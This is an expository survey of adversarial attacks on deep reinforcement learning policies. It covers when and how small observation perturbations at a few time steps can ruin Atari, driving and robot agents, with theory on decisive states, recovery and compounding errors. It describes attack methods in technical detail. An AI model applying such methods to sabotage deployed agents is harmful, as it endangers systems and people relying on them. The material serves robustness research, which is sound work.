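# Concentration of fragility in deep reinforcement learning policies at a few decisive states

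## How an agent can be attacked at only some of its time steps

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, to choose actions based on observations such as the picture on a game's screen. In 2017 several groups reported that a tiny, well-chosen change to the input can flip the output of these networks, a weakness already known in image classifiers. Unlike a classifier, which judges each picture separately, a game-playing network makes hundreds or thousands of choices in a row, and each choice affects what comes next. An attacker can therefore choose when to interfere as well as how. Experiments soon showed that interfering at a few time steps could lose the agent a point, crash a simulated car or topple a simulated robot.

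### The loop and its vocabulary

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard formalism. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, which is everything that affects what happens next, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. An episode is one run of this loop from a reset to a natural end, such as the end of a game, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training algorithms usually multiply a reward $i$ steps ahead by $\gamma^i$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, but Atari scores are plain sums. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is always a neural network.

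The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows policy $\pi$. Similarly, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ and then acts optimally.

The difference between $Q^\pi$ and $Q^*$ will be important. Suppose a wrong move in Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, leaves the paddle out of position, but a perfect player could still get back in time. Under $Q^*$, the wrong move is worth almost as much as the best one. If this particular policy plays badly from the unfamiliar position, though, the move is worth much less under $Q^\pi$.

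### Small changes to the input

An observation perturbation is a small change to what the agent observes that leaves the environment unchanged. In Pong, for example, the network receives a slightly wrong picture of the ball, while the ball itself stays where it is. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who intercepts each observation between the environment and the agent and passes on an altered one.

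Attacks are limited in size because an attacker could otherwise defeat any player by blacking out the screen. The usual limit, written $\epsilon$, is the most that any pixel's brightness may change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other limits cap the total change over the picture, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels heavily.

Within such a limit, the direction of the change matters far more than its size. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) added random noise to every frame of Pong and found that it did little harm to a trained policy's play at levels up to 0.02. Perturbations computed from the network's gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel pushes the output towards one action or another, succeeded at much lower levels.

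The attacker needs access to the network to compute that gradient. Researchers call an attacker with full knowledge of the network "white-box", and Ilahi and colleagues assume this knowledge for worst-case analysis. A "black-box" attacker doesn't have this knowledge and has to learn from the network's responses or build a substitute. Most of the experiments on timing assume white-box access, so their results show what a well-informed opponent could do but give little evidence of how likely such an opponent is.

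### The attack on every step, and the wish for fewer

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, perturbed every observation in the episode. They tested four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q^*$ and takes the action with the highest estimate, while A3C and TRPO learn probabilities over actions directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, they kept up to three of the best policies and averaged the return over ten episodes. Their perturbation pushed the network away from its top-ranked action, which they assumed to be the right one for a well-trained policy.

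In many cases, perturbations of at most $\epsilon = 0.001$ per pixel cut the return by half or more. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on the same scale, so saving the image in that format would erase the change. The result is striking but a little artificial, because the attacker has to alter the input after the software has converted the screen's pixel values to fractions. DQN policies were the most susceptible. When the limit applied to the total change instead, the best perturbation for one Pong frame drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game still did harm, but the harm shrank as the attacker knew less about the target.

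However, the experiment produces only one return per game and perturbation size, which doesn't show whether a policy loses a little at every step or everything at five steps.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called perturbing every frame the "uniform attack" and argued that it makes the attacker more likely to be detected. They also argued that it wastes effort, because rewards in many tasks are sparse and the attacker can remove little reward at most steps. Kos and Song similarly argued that an attack is easier to carry out if it requires less frequent perturbations.

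Lin and colleagues wrote the problem down as a budget. For an episode of $L$ steps the attacker sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 or 0 at each step $t$, meaning "perturb" or "leave alone", and picks a perturbation $\delta_t$ wherever the switch is on. The aim is to make the expected return as low as possible subject to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma,$$

where the budget $\Gamma$ is much smaller than $L$. The share of steps with the switch on is the attack rate.

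Nobody solves this problem exactly, because there are $2^L$ ways to set the switches (more than $10^{120}$ for a 400-step episode) and every action changes the observations that follow. Researchers instead treat when to attack and how to attack as separate problems, and use rules of thumb for the timing. Lin and colleagues attacked when the policy strongly preferred one action to another, and reported that attacking about a quarter of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Kos and Song attacked when the network's own estimate of $V^\pi$ was high, reasoning that a reward must then be close. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, predicted the consequences of each possible interference a few steps ahead, and succeeded by attacking at five steps or fewer. Since all of these methods rely on rules of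 thumb, each count is an upper bound on the number of steps an attack needs.

### What counts as a step

A claim such as "two steps were enough" depends on the test bed, and three kinds recur in this literature.

Machado and colleagues explain that frame skipping in Atari games repeats each chosen action for several frames, commonly four or five, so one wrong decision lasts for all of them. The network also usually receives the last four images stacked together, which lets it work out which way a ball is moving. Stacking makes attacked time steps harder to count, because an altered image that stays in the stack reaches the network at four decisions in a row, whereas altering the whole stack for one decision affects only that decision's input.

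The number of attacked steps per episode also depends on how lives are counted. Many games give the player several lives, and Machado and colleagues found that some researchers end an episode when the agent loses a life, while others end it when the game is over. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for this kind of research, describes Montezuma's Revenge as a game with five lives, so two perturbed steps per life would be ten per game. Sun and colleagues count the steps they attack in Pong and Breakout within one "life cycle". Pong has no lives, so the phrase presumably means a single point in that game. If so, a reader who thinks the figure covers a whole match will think the policy is much weaker than it is.

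The original Atari console had no source of randomness, as Machado and colleagues note, and its emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same states. If the policy is deterministic too, an attacker could replay the identical game as often as needed and look for the time step at which an attack would do the most damage. To add randomness, Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one.

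Sun and colleagues ran their driving experiments in TORCS, a racing simulator. The policy receives sensor readings, such as speed, distance from the middle of the road, engine speed and laser range-finding, and outputs a single steering value between −1 and 1. The reward rises with speed along the track and falls as the car strays from the middle of the track. Each episode in their comparison lasts 400 steps, so one perturbed step is 0.25% of the episode.

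Simulated robots come mostly from MuJoCo, a physics engine. In one such task, officially described in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a one-legged figure receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Each action sets three joint torques for 0.008 seconds. By default, an episode ends after 1,000 steps (eight seconds), or earlier if the body drops too low or leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

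Under that last rule, a hopper that falls at step 100 loses the reward from the remaining 900 steps, so a single stumble can wipe out most of the return. The Farama Foundation lets users turn the rule off. The hopper could then go on collecting any reward it still could after the same fall, and the measured loss might be quite different even with the same robot, policy and perturbation.

### One Pong rally

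Lin and colleagues illustrate their idea with a single rally. At step 25, the ball is far from the paddle, the policy does not strongly prefer any action, and a perturbation does not affect the reward. At step 84, the ball is close and the policy strongly favours moving up. A small perturbation at this step changes the action from "up" to "down", and the paddle misses the ball.

A wrong move at step 25 leaves the paddle slightly too low, but the next observation is clean again and the policy has almost sixty steps to correct itself. Just before contact, a wrong move uses up one step and undoing it takes another, and by then the ball has gone past. Whether one late mistake causes a miss depends on the set-up. Sun and colleagues found that one wrong step was never enough in their version of Pong, and that the paddle missed only after two.

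A rally chosen as an illustration proves little about Pong in general, let alone about other tasks. But it does show that the same interference can have no effect on the score at one moment and lose the agent a point at another.

### Three reasons for one lost point

When the perturbation at step 84 succeeds, three things have gone wrong together, and the score records only their joint effect.

The state was decisive in the task, meaning that one wrong action there greatly reduces the return even if all later play is optimal. In symbols, $Q^*$ for the wrong action is far below $Q^*$ for the best one. This is a property of Pong, so it would hold for a human player or any other network.

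The perturbation also flipped the action, which reflects how this particular network responds to its input. Kos and Song took one Pong frame and mapped which action their policy chose as they changed the image along two directions, one of them the direction of the attack. The map was fragmented, so small changes led to different actions. Some of these flips are harmless because Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and stay), but the map stayed fragmented after Kos and Song merged the duplicates. However, it covers a single frame, so it doesn't show whether actions are easier to flip at dangerous moments than at dull ones.

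Finally, the policy failed to recover, but the error came so close to contact with the ball that no player could have, so this failure is not a further fault in the policy. It might be one if the ball were further away. A policy that was rarely out of position during training may play badly from a position that is still tenable, and the lost point then reflects that poor play more than the original error.

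A fragile state is one where an allowed perturbation greatly reduces the return of the particular policy under attack, for whatever mix of reasons. A decisive state is not fragile if no allowed perturbation changes the network's choice there. A state that is not decisive can still be fragile if the policy cannot recover from a changed action. Theory offers ways to split the lost return into parts, but the attackers' rules of thumb do not separate them. Lin and colleagues took a strong preference for one action as a sign that the moment was critical, but Sun and colleagues later found strong preferences in a driving policy on stretches of straight road where little was at stake.

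Fragility is concentrated if a few steps account for most of the return that perturbations can destroy. An attack that succeeds by perturbing five steps does not show this by itself, because perturbing five random steps might have done nearly as well. Even where fragility is concentrated, it is still unclear whether the task or the policy causes it. If the task does, separately trained policies should fail at the same moments, and better training could do little more than make the right action at those moments harder to flip. If the policy does, weak spots should differ between policies, and some might be avoidable.

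## What theory says about the damage a few wrong actions can do

Simple algebra splits the loss of a point into a part due to the task and a part due to the policy. This split depends on the value of optimal play, which nobody knows exactly for a real video game, so it is more useful for planning experiments than for scoring them.

### The cost of a single error

Suppose a perturbation makes the policy $\pi$ take action $a'$ in state $s$, and the attacker then leaves the agent alone for the rest of the episode. The agent loses $V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,a')$. This is its expected return without the interference minus its expected return with it. Write $V^*(s)$ for the expected return from $s$ under optimal play. Adding and subtracting the optimal values gives

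$$V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,a')=\underbrace{\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a')\big]}_{\text{task's share}}+\underbrace{\big[\big(Q^*(s,a')-Q^\pi(s,a')\big)-\big(V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\big)\big]}_{\text{recovery share}}.$$

The task's share is what a perfect player would lose by making the same mistake. It is never negative, and a state is decisive if some action makes this share large. The recovery share is how far the policy falls short of perfect play after the error, minus how far it fell short before. It is zero if the policy performs as well in the new situation as in the old one.

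For example, suppose a perfect player could expect a return of 100 from some state and the policy under attack could expect 90. After the wrong action, the perfect player could still expect 98, but the policy could expect only 40. The policy's expected return has fallen by 50, of which 2 are due to the task and 48 to poor recovery. An experimenter who saw only the drop from 90 to 40 might well mistake the state for a decisive one.

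The recovery share can also be negative. If a Pong policy was about to miss the ball anyway, an attack that makes it miss does no damage. The task's share is a full point, because a perfect player would have returned the ball, but a recovery share of minus one point cancels it. A weak policy can therefore look robust because its return is already too low to fall much further, which is a reason to report the unattacked return next to the attacked one.

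The two shares are not quite as separate as the formula suggests. A proof by Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, takes a policy's shortfall at one state, splits off the cost of its action there, and repeats the split at every later state. The result is

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m\ge 0}\gamma^m\big(V^*(s_m)-Q^*(s_m,\pi(s_m))\big)\Big],$$

where $s_0=s$ and $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the states that the policy goes on to visit. In other words, a policy's whole shortfall is the sum of what its own mistakes cost in the task. Poor recovery is then a run of further mistakes that nobody forced. The task sets the price of each one, and the policy determines how many it makes.

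### Which errors an attacker can cause

So far $a'$ could be any action, but an attacker can use only the actions that some allowed perturbation produces. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the Sun and colleagues who attacked the driving policy) treats an attack as a change of policy. If the attacker replaces state $s$ with a nearby $h(s)$, the agent acts in $s$ as it normally would in $h(s)$, so it is in effect following another policy, $\pi_h(\cdot|s)=\pi(\cdot|h(s))$. All the perturbations within the size limit $\epsilon$ give a set of policies around the original one, and the strongest attack produces the policy in that set with the lowest return.

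This view separates the role of the network from that of the environment. The network determines which policies are in the set, and the return of the policy the attacker picks depends only on the environment. The view also makes the problem smaller, because a perturbation of an Atari screen is a whole image but changes at most 18 action probabilities.

However, Sun, Zheng and colleagues limit the size of each perturbation but not the number of perturbations, so their attacked agent can follow the changed policy at every step. An agent attacked at only five steps follows its original policy at all the others, so the damage depends much more on how well that policy recovers.

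They also show why looking for the most damaging single error can miss the worst attack. An attacker who only stops the agent from taking its best action at each step may do less harm than one who leads it into a trap through a series of errors that each do little harm alone. So a step may be important to an attacker even though a single error there does almost no harm. They sort existing rule-of-thumb attacks into four types and prove that each type fails to find the strongest attack in some environment.

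### The k-step worst-case return

To account for combinations of errors, one can work backwards from the end of the episode and keep track of how many perturbations the attacker has left. Let $A_\epsilon(s)$ be the set of actions that an allowed perturbation can produce in state $s$, and let $W_t(s,j)$ be the lowest expected return from step $t$ onward when the attacker may still perturb $j$ steps. For an episode of $T$ steps with undiscounted rewards and a deterministic policy,

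$$W_t(s,j)=\min\Big\{r(s,\pi(s))+\mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(s',j)\big],\ \min_{a\in A_\epsilon(s)}\Big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(s',j-1)\big]\Big)\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. After the last step nothing remains to collect, so $W_{T+1}=0$. With no perturbations left the attacker can only watch, so $W_t(s,0)$ is the ordinary value of the policy.

At each step, the attacker compares using a perturbation now with saving it for later. Working backward from the last step to the first, for every state and every $j$, gives $W_1(s_1,k)$. This is the k-step worst-case return, the lowest expected return an attacker can force by perturbing at most $k$ steps. If an altered image stays in the agent's stack of recent frames, the state in the formula must include that stack.

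This recursion doesn't require listing every pattern of attacked steps, because the future depends on how many perturbations remain, not on where the attacker used the others.

Operations researchers had already worked out this idea for a different purpose. Some robust planning methods assume the worst at every state simultaneously, which rarely happens and leads to overcautious plans. To avoid this, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, allowed the environment to deviate from its expected behaviour at most $D$ times. In their sequential version, the decision maker picks an action, an adversary called Nature decides whether to use one of its deviations, and the decision maker then sees what Nature did. They proved that backward induction over the state and the number of remaining deviations gives the best plan, with computing time that grows only in proportion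 to $D$.

The test used a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days and occasionally faces a rush of customers. A plan that allowed for about the expected number of rushes did about as well as one based on the actual probability of a rush. Planning for no rushes, or for a rush every day, did worse.

An action flip fits this model. The agent is in $s$, but the next state follows from $a'$ instead of $\pi(s)$, so from the outside the environment looks changed even though it isn't. Unlike in the model, the trained policy is fixed, so no decision maker chooses the best response and only Nature's minimisation remains.

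The plans themselves are harder to use as a defence. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reformulates the model as a game on $k+1$ copies of the state space. Each deviation moves play to the next copy, and on the last copy the adversary has to behave normally. The best action can depend on the number of deviations so far. Grand-Clément stresses that the decision maker therefore has to know this number, which ordinary robust models don't require. An agent usually can't detect that an observation has been falsified, so it can't count the deviations.

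What the attacker knows when choosing where to strike matters too. Mannor and colleagues also studied a version in which Nature fixes the faulty states in advance, and a faulty state stays the same on every visit, like a road sign with a sticker on it. Finding the best plan is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. An attacker who picks steps while watching the episode corresponds to the easier version, in which Nature does not choose in advance.

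For accidental faults, Mannor and colleagues use probability to choose $k$. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, their formula guarantees with at least 95% probability that no more than four do. This reasoning suits sensor glitches but not an attacker, who chooses when to interfere. For an attacker, $k$ has to be based on something else, such as how much interference would go unnoticed.

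Nobody can compute the recursion for every state of an Atari game or a simulated robot, because there are too many. The return a policy earns under an actual attack gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return, and certified bounds, where they exist, provide a lower bound.

The recursion also shows why researchers can't find the combined damage of several perturbations by measuring the damage of each one alone and adding up the results. In the version of Pong where one wrong step never caused a miss but two did, every single-step loss is zero, but two wrong steps together lose a point. The sum can also overstate the damage when several errors would each destroy the same reward, because it counts that reward more than once.

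### Three tasks with a return of 100

Three made-up tasks each last 100 steps, and an agent earns 100 on each if nobody attacks it. In all three, the attacker can always force a wrong action.

In task A, the agent earns a reward of 20 at each of five gates, and its actions at the other 95 steps don't affect its return. An attacker who knows where the gates are perturbs those five steps and reduces the return from 100 to 0. An attacker who perturbs five steps at random misses every gate about 77% of the time and hits 0.25 gates on average, which leaves an average return of 95.

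In task B, every step pays 1 for the right action. Any five perturbed steps leave 95, and timing is irrelevant.

Task C has the same rewards as B, but this particular policy never recovers from its first error and earns nothing from that step on. Perturbing step $t$ therefore leaves a total reward of $t-1$. Perturbing one random step leaves 49.5 on average, and perturbing five leaves about 16, because only the earliest of the five affects the total.

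The last column in the table shows the case where an engineer makes the best choice of five steps to make immune, and the attacker then perturbs five of the others.

| Task | One chosen step | One random step, on average | Five chosen steps | Five random steps, on average | Five chosen steps, after protecting five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five gates | 80 | 99 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| B: even reward | 99 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
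| C: no recovery | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | about 16 | 5 |

A five-step attack, at an attack rate of 5%, brings the return to 0 in both A and C, so these figures alone don't distinguish the two tasks. In A, the damage comes from five particular steps, and protecting those steps prevents it. In C, protecting the first five steps only makes the attacker wait until the sixth. By the one-step measure, the policy in C is even more fragile than the one in A, but its fragility is spread over most of the episode.

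A matched random control distinguishes the two tasks. It perturbs the same number of steps in the same grouping but at random times, and on average it leaves 95 in A but only about 16 in C. Matching the grouping matters too, because isolated random perturbations would almost never do harm in the Pong case above, and comparing them with two consecutive ones would exaggerate the importance of timing.

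Even the random control doesn't show how much of a loss comes from the task and how much from the policy's failure to recover. An error at step 1 of task C lowers the score by 100. The task's share is 1 and the recovery share is 99, because a perfect player could have carried on and collected the rest. If the first error instead ended the episode, as a fall does in the default version of Hopper, every score in the table's last row would stay the same, but the task's share would be the whole loss, since no player can earn anything after the episode ends. Scores from an ordinary attack therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and an experimenter would have to let a better player take over after the error.

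### When few states matter

The three tasks assume where the reward is. Some formal results in reinforcement learning start from a more general condition on how much is at stake in different states, though they were meant for studying learning rather than attacks.

Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often play almost perfectly even though their value estimates are still far off. He considered tasks with two actions and defined the action gap of a state as the difference between their optimal values, $|Q^*(s,1)-Q^*(s,2)|$. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate makes no mistake as long as each estimate is off by less than half the gap. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose the wrong action, but it loses little value by doing so.

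Farahmand's main theorem assumes that small gaps are rare. Under optimal play, the probability of being in a state with a gap between 0 and $x$ must be at most $c\,x^{\zeta}$ for some constants $c>0$ and $\zeta\ge 0$. If no estimate is off by more than $\eta$, the expected loss in return is at most a constant times $\eta^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta=1$, halving $\eta$ cuts this bound to a quarter. He illustrated the effect on a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95. After $k$ rounds of computation, the estimation error shrank roughly as $0.95^{k}$ and the actual loss roughly as $0.95^{1.85k}$.

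Part of this argument applies directly to attacks on networks that estimate values, such as DQN, and that part holds for any number of actions. If all the estimates stay within $\eta$ of the true optimal values after a perturbation, the task's share of the loss from the action the network picks is at most $2\eta$. To force an error with a large loss in the task's share, the attacker has to push at least one estimate away from its true value by at least half of that loss. A network with accurate and stable estimates would therefore be hardest to fool in the decisive states.

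This result is encouraging, but trained networks aren't guaranteed to satisfy its condition. A network's value estimate can be very accurate on a clean image and badly wrong on one that differs by less than one brightness level. The argument also doesn't apply to policies that output action probabilities directly, because they don't provide value estimates to compare.

The theorem also depends on a coefficient for how much more often the agent may end up in any region of the state space than an optimal player would. If the agent can reach states that optimal play never visits, this coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. An attack may leave the agent in such a state. The action gap is therefore informative about how much of a loss comes from the task itself, but much less informative about how well the agent recovers.

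In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compare two ways of learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, while offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards to work out which actions were good. They argue that the rewards help most in tasks where only a few states are critical. For example, a robot hand can approach an object in many ways but must grasp it carefully, and a robot crossing a large room can take many paths until it reaches a narrow doorway.

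They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions there have optimal values within $c/H$ of the best, where $c$ is a constant and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. All other states are critical. This definition depends on $Q^*$ and not on the policy's weaknesses, so it describes the task and is close to what "decisive" means here. They then assume that no policy spends more than a share $p_c$ of its time in critical states. With $p_c=1/H$, or roughly one critical step per effective horizon, they show that one offline method does at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors.

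The result depends on strong assumptions. States must appear in the recorded data as often as an optimal player visits them, every action must appear enough times in every state, and no episode can return more than 1. The limit on critical states is also a strong assumption for attacks, because it must hold for every policy, including one steered by an attacker. It therefore rules out tasks with a region of traps where an attacker could keep the agent.

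Kumar and colleagues describe having few critical states as a condition that some practical tasks plausibly meet, but they don't count the critical states in any robot task or Atari game. Their experiments compare how well the learning methods perform, which is at best indirect evidence that critical states are few. In one simulated grasping task with expert data, the tuned offline method succeeded 52% of the time and cloning 33%, but in a task with a door, the offline method succeeded 79% of the time and cloning 86%. Their counterexample is a "cliffwalk", where every state is critical because a wrong step anywhere sends the agent over the edge, and Task C is a cliffwalk when an error ends the episode.

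### When errors compound

Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert, addresses recovery more directly. The learner trains on situations the expert encountered, but a single mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $p$ in the situations the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the learner's expected cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2p$. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any step and can affect every step after it.

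With $T=100$ and $p=0.01$, the learner makes about one mistake per episode if its error rate stays constant, but the bound allows an extra loss of 100, the most it can lose in an episode. Task C behaves this way. Even without an attacker, an agent that errs at random on 1% of steps loses an average of 1 in tasks A and B and about 37 in task C.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the $T^2p$ bound is tight, meaning that mistakes do this much damage in some tasks. They also give a better bound for learners that act well in the situations their own actions lead to. Let $p$ now be the error rate in those situations, and $u$ the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is then at most $uTp$. If the expert can recover within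 a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is, but if even the expert cannot, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again $T^2p$.

For an optimal expert, $u$ is the part of the loss at the worst possible state that is due to the task. Comparing the two bounds is therefore another way to separate the effects of the task and the policy. Even if the task is forgiving, with a $u$ of 1 or 2, the learner can lose nearly everything because it has never been trained to recover from its mistakes.

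Training can sometimes fix this. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger method, the learner acts for itself, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on all the data so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that access to an expert who answers questions doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee over plain cloning. The proof uses tasks where the learner can't recover from a mistake, and practice helps only when recovery is possible.

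It isn't clear how often errors compound this badly in the test beds that attack researchers use. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reports experiments in which imitators learned to control a walking robot in MuJoCo and to play the Atari game Beam Rider, for episodes of different lengths. The total reward was scaled so that it did not grow with episode length. The $T^2p$ bound would still allow the shortfall in scaled reward to grow in proportion to $T$, but as episodes got longer, the shortfall stayed about the same for the robot and shrank slightly in Beam Rider.

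These results cover only two environments, and the imitators made only their own errors, mostly close to the path the expert had shown them. An attacker can choose both the error and its timing, and would pick those from which the policy recovers worst. A policy that rarely loses much from its own mistakes could still have a few states where one well-chosen error ruins the episode.

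## Attack experiments in Atari games

The first experiments to count how few steps an attacker needs used Atari games. In 2017 Lin and colleagues needed to attack about a quarter of the steps in an episode, and in 2019 another group reported about 1%. The studies counted steps over different stretches of play and stopped at different amounts of damage, so their percentages aren't directly comparable and the drop doesn't establish that the policies were far weaker than previously thought.

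### Choosing the moment from the network's output

The cheapest rules look only at what the network puts out for the current picture. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one,

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a|s)-\min_a \pi(a|s),$$

and perturbed the observation whenever $c$ reached a threshold. A higher threshold gives a lower attack rate. For DQN, they first converted the value estimates into probabilities with a softmax, which weights each action by $e^{Q}$ and divides by the sum of the weights. Their perturbations tried to make the policy take its least favourite action, not just any wrong one.

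Lin et al. (2017) attacked DQN and A3C policies in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. In each case they looked for the smallest share of steps they could attack and still reduce the return as much as attacking every step did. The average was 25%. This criterion is demanding because it requires the full drop in return. If perturbing 5% of the steps had removed nine tenths of the return and another 20% had removed the rest, the figure would still have been 25%.

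Kos and Song instead used the network's estimate of the state's value to decide when to attack. They attacked an A3C policy in Pong whenever this estimate exceeded 1.4, about 120 frames per episode. They set no fixed criterion for success and compared the return curves with those from other ways of spacing the attack.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, restricted the attacker much further. Their attacker could not see inside the network and could alter only a few pixels. To choose the moment, they used the entropy of the action probabilities,

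$$\zeta(s)=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s),$$

where $m$ is the number of actions. The entropy is 1 if the policy has no preference at all and close to 0 if it is almost certain. The attacker perturbed the frames where it fell below a threshold. In the Pong game they used as an illustration, those were the frames with the ball close to the paddle.

The attacks targeted pretrained policies from a public collection, trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR on six games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. For each chosen frame, a genetic algorithm tried up to 400 combinations of pixel position and brightness, stopping if one changed the action. The perturbations covered a tiny area, but a chosen pixel could take any brightness from black to white.

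The most extreme result that Qu and colleagues highlight from 24 combinations of game and algorithm came from Breakout, where a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. Altering one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the average total of 535, cut the DQN policy's return from 224 to 13.7. Under the same settings, they altered 27 frames to cause a large drop in the PPO policy's return in Breakout.

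DQN's low count may partly reflect how few frames the rule selected, so the two counts do not show that its policy was more than four times as fragile. The softmax flattens DQN's value estimates. Two actions with values of 1.0 and 0.9, for example, get probabilities of about 52% and 48%, even if the network ranks them reliably. Fewer frames then fall below any given entropy threshold. Qu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why DQN policies in Pong and Seaquest held up until the threshold was close to 1.

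### Looking ahead

Under all three rules, the decision to attack depends only on the current picture. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) argue in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such threshold rules make it hard to find the right place to attack because they ignore long-term impact.

Lin and colleagues had already tried an attack that plans ahead, but its purpose was to steer the policy to a state chosen by the attacker. A video-prediction model forecasts where sequences of actions would lead, a planner picks the sequence that ends closest to the target, and a perturbation induces the first action. The attacker replans at every step. In three of the five games, the policy reached the target state more than 70% of the time, over as many as 40 steps. The attack worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate.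 Because it perturbs every step, the attack is evidence that an attacker can induce a planned sequence of errors, but not that a few errors are enough.

Sun and colleagues used prediction to attack at fewer steps. They trained a model on about 20 million frames to predict the next state from the current state and action. In Atari, it predicted the contents of the console's memory, such as the ball's position, instead of the screen. At each step, the attacker predicted the outcome of every sequence of $N$ consecutive wrong actions and struck if an outcome was far enough from normal play. They wrote the measure of this difference by hand for each game, multiplying the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball was about to get past.

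Sun and colleagues attacked A3C policies in Pong and Breakout and averaged their results over 20 random seeds. In both games, the paddle still caught the ball with $N=1$ but missed it with $N=2$. The attack worked well only for a certain range of thresholds. If the threshold was too low, the attacker struck when little was at stake, and if it was too high, the attacker rarely struck.

Their other method doesn't need a measure written for each game. A second network learns by reinforcement, with the victim's losses as its reward, when to strike and which wrong action to cause. A hard cap limits the number of strikes per episode. This attacker needed three steps in both games, one more than the attacker with the hand-written measure. (The same two methods also succeeded in a driving simulator and on simulated robots.)

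Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, learned only the timing and left the perturbation to a standard gradient method. Their attacker is a network with two choices at each step, to perturb or to leave alone. They replaced the fixed budget of steps with a price $\lambda$ per perturbation, so the attacker's reward at each step is

$$-r_t-\lambda b_t,$$

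where $r_t$ is the victim's reward and $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker perturbs the step and 0 otherwise. They proved that, as long as the budget actually constrains the attacker, every budget has a matching price with the same best attack. With a price of 0.1 in Pong, ten perturbations cost the attacker as much as one point is worth, so it has a reason to save them for moments when a point depends on them.

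The proof doesn't give the penalty that matches a particular budget, so Yu and colleagues had to try several. Their rule of thumb is to start near the return the victim could lose, divided by the number of steps in an episode.

They also built a small example in which the simpler rules fail against a perfect player. The player makes three decisions in a row, and the attacker may spoil two of them. The best attack spoils the first and third, which takes the player into a branch with a worse ending. An attacker who follows rules based on high value or strong preference spoils the second and third, because values rise as the reward gets closer and a mistake at the first decision seems almost harmless at the time.

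The attacks targeted DQN policies from *Dopamine* in Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Riverraid and Battlezone. Conditions were harder for the attacker than in some earlier work because the environment used sticky actions, repeating the previous action with probability 0.25, and the attacker could alter only the newest of the four stacked frames. Even so, after full training the attacker made the policy lose every point in Pong while perturbing 3.9% of the steps.

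### What the percentages measure

These results give several very different figures for the same games. Much of the disagreement is about what the researchers counted.

Breakout gives the player five lives, so Qu and colleagues' six frames come to little more than one per life. Sun and colleagues count steps within a single life, or a single point in Pong, so their two steps would come to ten over a full game of Breakout. By this count, Qu and colleagues' DQN policy needed fewer errors to lose a ball than Sun and colleagues' A3C policy, which survived any single wrong step. The DQN policy may have been worse at recovering, and it may also have lost some lives without the attacker's help, since a policy that averages 224 points presumably misses the ball eventually.

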